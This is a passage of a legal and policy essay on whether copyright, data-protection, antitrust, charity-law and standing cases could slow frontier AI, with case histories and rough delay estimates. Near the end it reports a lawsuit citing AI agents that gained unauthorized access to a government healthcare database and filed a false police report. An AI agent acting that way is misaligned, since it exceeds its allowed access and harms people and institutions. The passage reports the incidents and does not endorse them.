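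How much AI developers would pay for books depends on whether training is fair use. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a book, scan it and train on it without a license. At an assumed $30 to buy and scan each book, seven million books would cost $210 million. If training required a license, the price could be much higher. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company paid $5,000 per title for three years, split between author and publisher. At that price, seven million books would cost $35 billion, or 43 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. A developer would instead license only the most useful books. Half a million of them would cost $2.5 billion, about 3 percent of what Anthropic raised.

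A frontier developer can afford copyright costs that a startup with $100 million cannot. A license for a book costs about the same whether the buyer has a thousand customers or a billion, so licensing tends to protect the richest companies from new competitors. Universities and nonprofits would also struggle to pay. People who want AI slowed could still see some benefit if fewer companies were racing, but the remaining companies would be the ones whose models worry them most.

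The opposing view is that current methods can't survive a real loss on fair use. Developers train on trillions of words from billions of web pages, and nobody could find all the owners, let alone negotiate with them. If an appeals court held that each page needed permission, every existing model would be unlawful, and class actions could follow against every developer. Those suits might scare off investors who were not worried by $1.5 billion.

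Registration limits how much copyright lawsuits can slow AI. Most web pages have no copyright registration, so their owners could recover only their actual losses, which are often close to zero and rarely worth suing over. The serious liability comes from registered books, newspapers, music and films, whose owners are organized enough to sell licenses. Developers could license those works, filter out others, and rely more on public domain text, commissioned material and text generated by other models, though copyright owners would probably challenge the generated text too.

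Music comes closest to the outcome Ellen hoped for. Three companies control most commercially important recordings, so an AI music generator can't easily do without them. They sued the startups Suno and Udio in 2024. Warner Music, one of the three, settled with Suno in November 2025. Besides payment, Suno agreed to retire its existing models and launch new ones trained under license. The lawsuits did force a company to replace its models, but Suno described the replacements as more advanced.

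The delay these lawsuits could cause depends heavily on the remedy. For a rough estimate, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that appeals courts reject fair use for training, a 10 percent chance that a judge then stops a developer instead of making it pay, and a six-month halt while the developer retrains on licensed data. The expected delay is 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 months, or about five days. If the chance of a stop were 50 percent, the delay would be 27 days. Nobody has measured these values, but the chance of a stop should be low given eBay, Lee's ruling and the terms of the Anthropic settlement. The estimate also assumes that Congress would do nothing if developers lost.

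### Moves to exempt training

Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019, and Singapore passed a similar copyright exception in 2021 that contracts cannot override. A developer that lost a copyright suit in the United States could train its models in either country.

In 2024 Britain proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let rights holders opt out, but ministers retreated after protests from musicians and authors. Australia's government ruled out an exception in October 2025. Two months later, a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a compulsory license as a compromise. Developers could train on any lawfully accessed work, and owners could not refuse but would receive royalties.

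In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect training as fair use, warning that American companies would otherwise lose to Chinese ones. A US Copyright Office report in May concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and it recommended letting the licensing market develop before Congress acted. Trump fired the head of the office the day after its release. In July, he said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book. The White House repeated its view that training is lawful in March 2026, but recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts.

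In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. It would not protect them from copyright claims.

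A loss for the companies on appeal would change this quickly. Congress has closed legal openings within a few years when they threatened a whole industry, though publishers, film studios and record labels would fight a full exemption much harder than anyone fought for the snail darter. The closest precedent is the player piano. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies of the songs they played, so manufacturers owed composers nothing. A year later Congress gave composers a right to two cents a roll, and once a composer had licensed one manufacturer, any other could make rolls of that song at the same rate.

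## Data protection orders and privacy lawsuits

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a national regulator can order a company to stop using people's data immediately, and the order stays in force while the company argues its case. For someone seeking delay, this is better than a copyright suit, in which the developer keeps training and selling during the years before a ruling.

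The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Text scraped from the web is full of names, personal posts and claims about people, so almost every large training set contains such information. A regulator can open a case on its own initiative, and nobody has to prove a financial loss. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

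### Training without consent

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Developers can't ask permission from everyone who appears on a web page, so most of them rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a use without consent if the company's reasons are good enough. National regulators agreed on how to apply this basis to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which they coordinate.

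The opinion sets out a three-step test. The company must have a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose, which it doesn't if a less intrusive method would work. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, and that depends partly on what they could reasonably expect when they put the information online. A developer can improve its position with safeguards, such as skipping websites whose owners object to crawlers or letting people opt out. A regulator applying the test is therefore likely to demand improvements rather than refuse outright.

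For models already trained unlawfully, the EDPB listed much harsher measures. A regulator can order the company to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem instead.

The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the unlawful training counts against the developer when it runs the model, and other companies that use the model are expected to check where it came from. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A model is anonymous if the chance of extracting someone's data, directly or through ordinary prompts, is insignificant. The Munich and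 London courts disagreed over a similar question in copyright, and regulators also disagree about whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that language models don't store any.

### What the halts stopped

| Case | Length of halt | What stopped | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | The service in Italy | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age checks |
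| Meta in the EU, 2024–25 | 11 months | Training on Europeans' public posts | Clearer notices, easier objections, removal of identifying details, output filters |
| X's Grok in the EU, 2024 | Permanent | Training on about 12 weeks of Europeans' posts | Gave up those posts |
| DeepSeek in Italy, since January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 | The app in Italy | Nothing that satisfied the regulator |

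On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI made the changes in the table within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and they affected a product with very many users. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for a month, but the order did not delay any training run. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its best model at the time, two weeks before the order.

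The regulator continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a legal basis. A Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether the training was lawful. According to PPC Land (2026), the court reasoned that Italy should have passed the case to Dublin, as other regulators did, because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its main EU office in February 2024. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers mostly to the regulator of the country where that office is.

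OpenAI had incorporated the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and American technology companies commonly set up subsidiaries in Ireland. By March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, including the Polish regulator, which had received the complaint on Ellen's list.

Formal data protection complaints move slowly in Ireland. In January 2025, an EU court ruled that the Irish regulator had been wrong to refuse to investigate a complaint about Meta filed in May 2018. A complainant there may wait longer than a newspaper suing over copyright in New York.

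The Irish regulator has been faster when it negotiates. Meta planned to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024, and campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries. Under pressure from the regulator, Meta postponed this that month and didn't start until May 27, 2025. The pause deprived Meta of one source of data but did not stop it from training models, and it released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024. The pause also delayed Meta's chatbot in Europe. Meta said it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant without local posts, but it launched the chatbot in March 2025 without them.

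In a last attempt to stop Meta in court, a German consumer group applied for an injunction on May 12, 2025, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The Cologne appeals court refused eleven days later. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that welcomed the ruling, says the court found Meta's plan compatible with the GDPR. By then Meta could point to the safeguards it had added during the pause, so the regulator's intervention may have helped it win. Hamburg's regulator also prepared an emergency order to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three more months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), but it dropped the plan when the training began.

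The Irish regulator took X to court in August 2024 over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts from May 7 to August 1, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead regulator had used such powers over AI. xAI, which makes Grok, still released Grok-2 that August. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into Grok's training on Europeans' public posts, which suggests the settlement had not ended the practice.

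DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025, the regulator banned the company from processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The ban didn't restrict DeepSeek's training in China, and the company kept releasing models. Anyone in Italy can still download those models and run them on another company's servers.

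Other countries have obtained similar results. Brazil ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts in July 2024 and lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads for about ten weeks in 2025.

### Europe considers looser rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would trim several EU digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to the European Data Protection Board's February 2026 statement *Digital Omnibus*, regulators thought the article unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest for this in some cases.

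National governments rejected the article in an April 2026 draft, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. A May draft also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On October 21, with Ireland chairing the talks, the governments agreed on a text that restored it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Final negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. As of early December 2026, the existing rules still apply.

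Readers of the October text disagree about how much it would change. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that any use of personal data for AI would automatically be lawful. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the new article refers to the part of the GDPR that requires this. People would also keep their right to object. Cornelißen's reading seems more likely to survive in court, but a regulator would find it harder to call a company's interest too weak when the law itself endorses that interest.

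A less noticed part of the text would bar developers from deliberately collecting sensitive data, such as health information, for training, and would require them to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would only have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Nobody can easily remove one person's diagnosis from a trained model, so an output filter would often be enough. That would remove one of the better grounds for ordering a company to erase a model.

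Enforcement seems to explain only part of the proposal. PPC Land traces it partly to years of inconsistent action by national regulators, and the halts surely gave companies grounds for complaint. But when the Commission published it, the only fine over ChatGPT's launch had already been suspended. The wider package also postponed deadlines in the AI Act and would relax rules on cookies and data breach reporting, which had little to do with chatbots. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued that the GDPR raises data costs for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones. The Commission would probably have proposed something similar if Italy had never blocked ChatGPT.

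### Model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has nevertheless made several companies destroy models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum, a photo storage app, trained facial recognition software on millions of faces from its customers' pictures. A settlement that became final in 2021 required the company to delete that software. By then it had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and released newer models that it said did not use the photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data through a diet app from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2022 it paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look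 for shoplifters in hundreds of stores, and the system often flagged innocent customers. In 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology and had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

These orders all involved narrow software, not general-purpose models. Each company had gathered the data from its own customers, so the FTC could easily connect the data to the software. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. A company defending a model trained on trillions of words would object that the order destroyed the whole model because of a small part of its data.

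The FTC is also unlikely to try soon. Its investigation of OpenAI, which became public in July 2023, had produced no order two years later. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review its past orders for any that unduly burdened AI, and that December the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

Private suits over scraped personal data have done worse. In June 2023, sixteen anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI, warning of civilizational collapse in a 157-page complaint and asking for a temporary freeze on commercial development of its products. They withdrew the suit within three months. Another law firm filed a similar case, which Judge Chhabria, who later heard the authors' case against Meta, dismissed in May 2024. He objected to the complaint's length and to policy grievances that he thought courts could not resolve. After a judge dismissed a similar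 suit against Google, the plaintiffs' lawyers rewrote it as a copyright case.

The main difficulty for these plaintiffs is that American law gives people few rights over information that is already public. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the federal hacking law. Illinois is an exception because its residents can sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition search engine from billions of scraped photos, settled such a class action because it couldn't afford to lose. It had little cash, so it gave the class a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, which means class members now profit if Clearview grows.

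### Could an order slow frontier training?

Under the first of the four tests, a developer doesn't need permission to train on personal data, in Europe or anywhere else. Meta in effect waited for approval in 2024 and 2025, but it had an Irish headquarters and was training on its own European users' data. A developer that scrapes the web from another country has much less contact with a European regulator before its model is finished.

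That timing also weakens the second test. By the time a regulator notices a chatbot, the developer has already paid for the training run, and an order threatens its European sales. Those sales can be valuable, but the developer can still fund its next model with revenue from other countries.

Training, at least, is easy to move. A developer can leave Europeans' posts out of its training data, as Meta did, or stay out of one country, as DeepSeek did in Italy. European regulators also have trouble enforcing orders against a company with no presence in Europe. Italy, France and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete their residents' data, and in 2023 France added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not complied.

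The remedies are the strongest part of data protection law, since regulators can order a halt without a trial and can, in principle, have a model erased. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that a regulator would make a frontier developer erase its best model, and cleaning the data and retraining took five months, the expected delay would be 0.02 × 5 months, or about three days a year, for that one company. The 2 percent is a guess and may be too high, since European regulators have yet to order the erasure of a large language model. The full five months would apply only if the developer had no newer model in training.

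A ruling by the EU's highest court that training on scraped personal data is unlawful would have a much larger effect, because developers would have to retrain their models or give up a market of about 450 million people. But regulators have not taken that position, and the EU's governments now want the law to permit such training.

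## Antitrust cases and challenges to company structure

Authors and privacy regulators can ask for AI training to stop, but antitrust plaintiffs ask for more competition, and companies that face more competition tend to release products sooner.

American antitrust law protects competition between businesses over price, quality and new products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade and bars companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block mergers that would substantially reduce competition. Private plaintiffs injured by a loss of competition can sue for three times their damages. An antitrust remedy would slow AI mainly if it took money or computing power away from the companies that train the largest models.

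### Deals and partnerships

Merger review is the part of antitrust law most like a permit. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. An agency that objects can ask a judge to block the deal. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm. Nvidia gave up two months later and became the dominant seller of AI chips without buying Arm.

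Frontier developers have mostly not needed mergers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google bought minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and supplied them with computing power. In January 2024 the FTC required all five companies to hand over information about these partnerships, which were worth more than $20 billion. A year later its staff reported that the investors had received shares of revenue and rights to be consulted, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services. The staff worried that developers would find it hard to switch clouds and that other startups would struggle to get chips and engineers. The inquiry was only a study and ended without an order.

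Britain's competition authority spent more than a year reviewing Microsoft's deal with OpenAI before deciding, in March 2025, that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that the deal fell outside its merger powers. It had already let Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic stand. A successful challenge to Microsoft's terms might even have helped OpenAI grow. After Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in January 2025, OpenAI signed very large contracts with other suppliers.

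### The Google search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth billions of dollars. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025, before Mehta had to rule on the AI investments, the department dropped its demand that Google sell them, saying that a sale could have unintended consequences for AI. That demand was probably the most promising opportunity in any of the antitrust cases for people who wanted to limit a frontier developer's funding.

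Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025. He let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He was reluctant to impose harsher remedies because generative AI was already changing the market. Chatbot companies had attracted huge investments and looked like the first serious threat to Google in years. He also feared that Google would use exclusive contracts to dominate chatbots, so he extended the ban to its Gemini app.

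The data sharing could speed up Google's AI rivals. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had testified that Google refused OpenAI's request for search data and that having it would help OpenAI build a better product faster. Nearly five years passed between the government's complaint and the remedies ruling. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the following month.

### Musk's suits against OpenAI and Apple

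Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 for building ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. They alleged that the exclusive arrangement shut out other chatbots. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that they asked for triple damages and a permanent injunction against the arrangement. The injunction would let Musk's chatbot compete for iPhone users but would not limit what OpenAI could train.

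In November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman in Texas let X Corp's antitrust lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI proceed, without judging its merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that Apple and Musk's companies resolved their part of the dispute on undisclosed terms in September 2026, while the claims against OpenAI continued. The court later refused to show OpenAI the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

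A rival's lawsuit can still distract managers and use up legal budgets, whatever remedy the rival seeks. But OpenAI released new models throughout this case and while xAI was accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed the trade secret suit in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

### The Bell decree and the largest training runs

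The strongest evidence that antitrust can speed innovation comes from a 1956 settlement with the Bell telephone system, which the government had sued in 1949 for shutting other companies out of the telephone equipment market. Under the settlement, a consent decree, Bell kept its equipment maker but had to license its existing patents for free and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. The licenses covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all American patents in force.

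The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer published a study of the decree in 2020. They matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same technology class and year that had drawn equally many citations before the lawsuit. Then they counted how often later patents by other companies cited each group, as a measure of how much people built on the inventions. The estimate compares two changes:

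effect = (Bell after − Bell before) − (matched patents after − matched patents before)

Comparing Bell's patents with the matched patents removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in patenting. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the matched patents, mostly because of small and young companies. The whole increase came from outside telecommunications. In telecommunications, Bell still ran the telephone network and bought from its own equipment maker, so a competitor with a free license had few customers to sell to.

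Mehta's order resembles the Bell decree, since Google has to share something valuable and stop using exclusive contracts. The study doesn't show that such an order would produce more capable frontier models, though. It measured how many inventors built on existing technology, and an order that helps smaller companies catch up may do little to improve the leader's models.

Breaking up the richest companies could slow AI, because the largest training runs need more money and chips than small companies can raise. Suppose a court split the developer with the most computing power into two equal companies. If compute would otherwise double every year, each half would be a year behind where the whole company would have been. But the next-largest developer would then take the lead, and if it had 80 percent as much compute as the old leader, the frontier would be set back by only about four months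 (log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 years). A full year's delay would require breaking up every leading developer at about the same time and preventing the pieces from pooling their compute or renting more.

Antitrust cases move slowly. The government sued to break up AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took effect in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order a year later. Breaking up an AI company would also leave more companies competing to build advanced AI, and all of them would have to agree to any later pause.

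### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law may do more to prevent a slowdown than to cause one. The companies that want to slow down say they can't do so alone because competitors would overtake them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But an agreement between competitors to hold back products is close to a textbook violation of the Sherman Act.

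*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause might violate antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A joint pause might count as an agreement to limit output, since its purpose is to stop competitors from developing and releasing products.

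Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops work on it. The other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of pause | Who decides to stop | Antitrust risk |
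| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that each developer hires separately | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| Formal agreement | All developers, under a joint commitment | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The features that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

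Safety may not work as a defense even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to litigate for years to find out.

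Judges have reason to distrust agreements between competitors to slow development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled that year. An antitrust exemption broad enough to cover any agreement described as cautious could have protected them.

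In September 2026, paying AI subscribers filed a class action over what they see as a private agreement among AI companies to slow down. The Associated Press reports that, in their view, the companies reached it mostly on September 12, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Dario Amodei's proposal. The plaintiffs also cite a safety petition about competitive pressure that senior employees signed in July. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Public statements of support are weak proof of an agreement, and the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the companies also made commitments to one another.

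Damages can be large even if each subscriber loses little. Suppose 50 million people pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 10 percent less. The loss is $1.2 billion a year, which antitrust law triples to $3.6 billion. Any one of the companies could be liable for the full amount.

Officials have offered the companies little reassurance. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). That December, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies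 didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has since described the exemption request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley also ruled out an exemption.

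Antitrust law has not prevented every kind of safety cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed that year to share safety information. Antitrust also isn't the only obstacle to a pause. No developer stopped when a 2023 open letter asked them all to do so for six months, and each had the simpler reason that it couldn't trust the others to stop. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to halt at defined danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

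### OpenAI and its charitable mission

Charity law can bear on AI safety more directly, at least for OpenAI. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue to enforce this. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares.

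Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million, had already sued, saying its leaders had betrayed the charity he funded. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. However, she thought the harm would be irreparable if OpenAI was using charitable donations to turn itself into a business. Copyright owners have trouble proving irreparable harm when they seek injunctions. The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

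The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, achieved more without a trial. Two outside coalitions were pressing them to act. One, a group of more than 60 California charities and community organizations, mainly wanted the nonprofit to receive the full value of its assets. The other wrote an open letter in April 2025, *Not For Private Gain*, signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The letter argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of the company, because control let it put its mission ahead of profit when the two conflicted. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

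OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can block a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

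None of the copyright, privacy or zoning cases has produced a power like that. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object, and because the Japanese investor SoftBank could withhold at least $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. OpenAI also couldn't easily move a charity's assets beyond their reach. But the outcome didn't slow OpenAI, since it gave investors ordinary shares and made it easier to raise money for larger models.

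The safeguards also depend on people using them. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and shortly after the restructuring Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. The mission is vague enough that OpenAI's managers can argue that building AI quickly benefits humanity. OpenAI's charter is more specific, promising that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But the charter is a statement of policy, and a judge might well decline to enforce it.

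Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and was never a charity, so an attorney general has no charitable assets there to protect. Only its shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting its public purpose. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shareholders who together hold $2 million of the shares can bring such a suit. It would be hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the decision.

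## Who may sue, who may pay and whether motive matters

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who had worked on AI policy for several years, sued OpenAI, representing himself. He asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures that, he wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, it had itself called for. The judge dismissed the case that September because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case, and did not decide how dangerous AI is.

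The reasoning in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (D. Haw. 2025) would apply to almost anyone who sued in federal court out of fear of AI. Most of Hunt's complaint described what AI "could" or "may" do to Hawaii's jobs, tourism and language. Someone who sues to prevent a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending", and the judge found these predictions too speculative. They also described harm to the whole state, not to Hunt in particular. Hunt replied that his expertise in AI safety set him apart, but the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from the Sierra Club in 1972, and expertise in a problem still doesn't count as an injury.

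An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to sell similar systems in Hawaii, so the judge doubted that the order would remedy anything. This potential for displacement was one reason Hunt could not pursue the case.

Hunt relied on a 2007 case that allowed Massachusetts to challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though winning would have done little to slow global warming. The judge pointed out that Congress had authorized that kind of challenge. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI risk. Hunt got permission to amend the complaint, and that October OpenAI raised the same objections again, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

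A small risk is sometimes enough for standing. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule that allowed continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. One estimate put each person's added lifetime risk of skin cancer at 1 in 200,000. The group had about half a million members, so two or three of them would probably get cancer because of the rule. Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. But his figure is a personal judgment, while the cancer estimate came from an accepted model of how ozone loss harms people. A judge would also still ask what the competitors would do.

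The people with the most at stake may not exist yet. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) asks how lawyers who have spoken for marginalized groups could do the same for future generations. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations, but American federal courts require a living plaintiff with an injury.

### Fear of an accident

The law may not cover the harm a plaintiff fears, even if the plaintiff has a right to be heard. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), according to FindLaw, was an association of residents around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, who opposed running either reactor at Three Mile Island. After the 1979 accident wrecked one reactor, the owner wanted to restart the other. PANE joined the NRC's proceeding and argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage the stability of nearby communities. The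 NRC declined to take evidence on this, but the D.C. Circuit sided with PANE.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in April 1983. The justices accepted that human health includes psychological health, but they held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment, according to ELR's summary, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and a risk is not a change in the physical environment. By the same reasoning, people living beside a data center that needs federal approval could make the agency study the facility's noise and heat, but not their fear of the AI models running there.

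### Suing in state court

The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 avoided the federal standing rules by suing in a California court. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association had lost money or property, as the state's unfair competition law requires, because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. A year later the US Supreme Court told doctors who opposed an abortion pill that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work, which is much more likely to give them standing in California court than in federal court.

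Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs also emphasize harm that has already happened. Their complaint begins with incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a 2026 post by a non-lawyer, suggests this approach. It argues that American courts will stop people from repeating conduct that has already killed but resist speculating about what might kill. It compares an uncontrolled AI to a dangerous pet whose owner fails to restrain it. The judge may still see a large gap between a hacked database and human extinction. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also advised caution about suits over existential risk.

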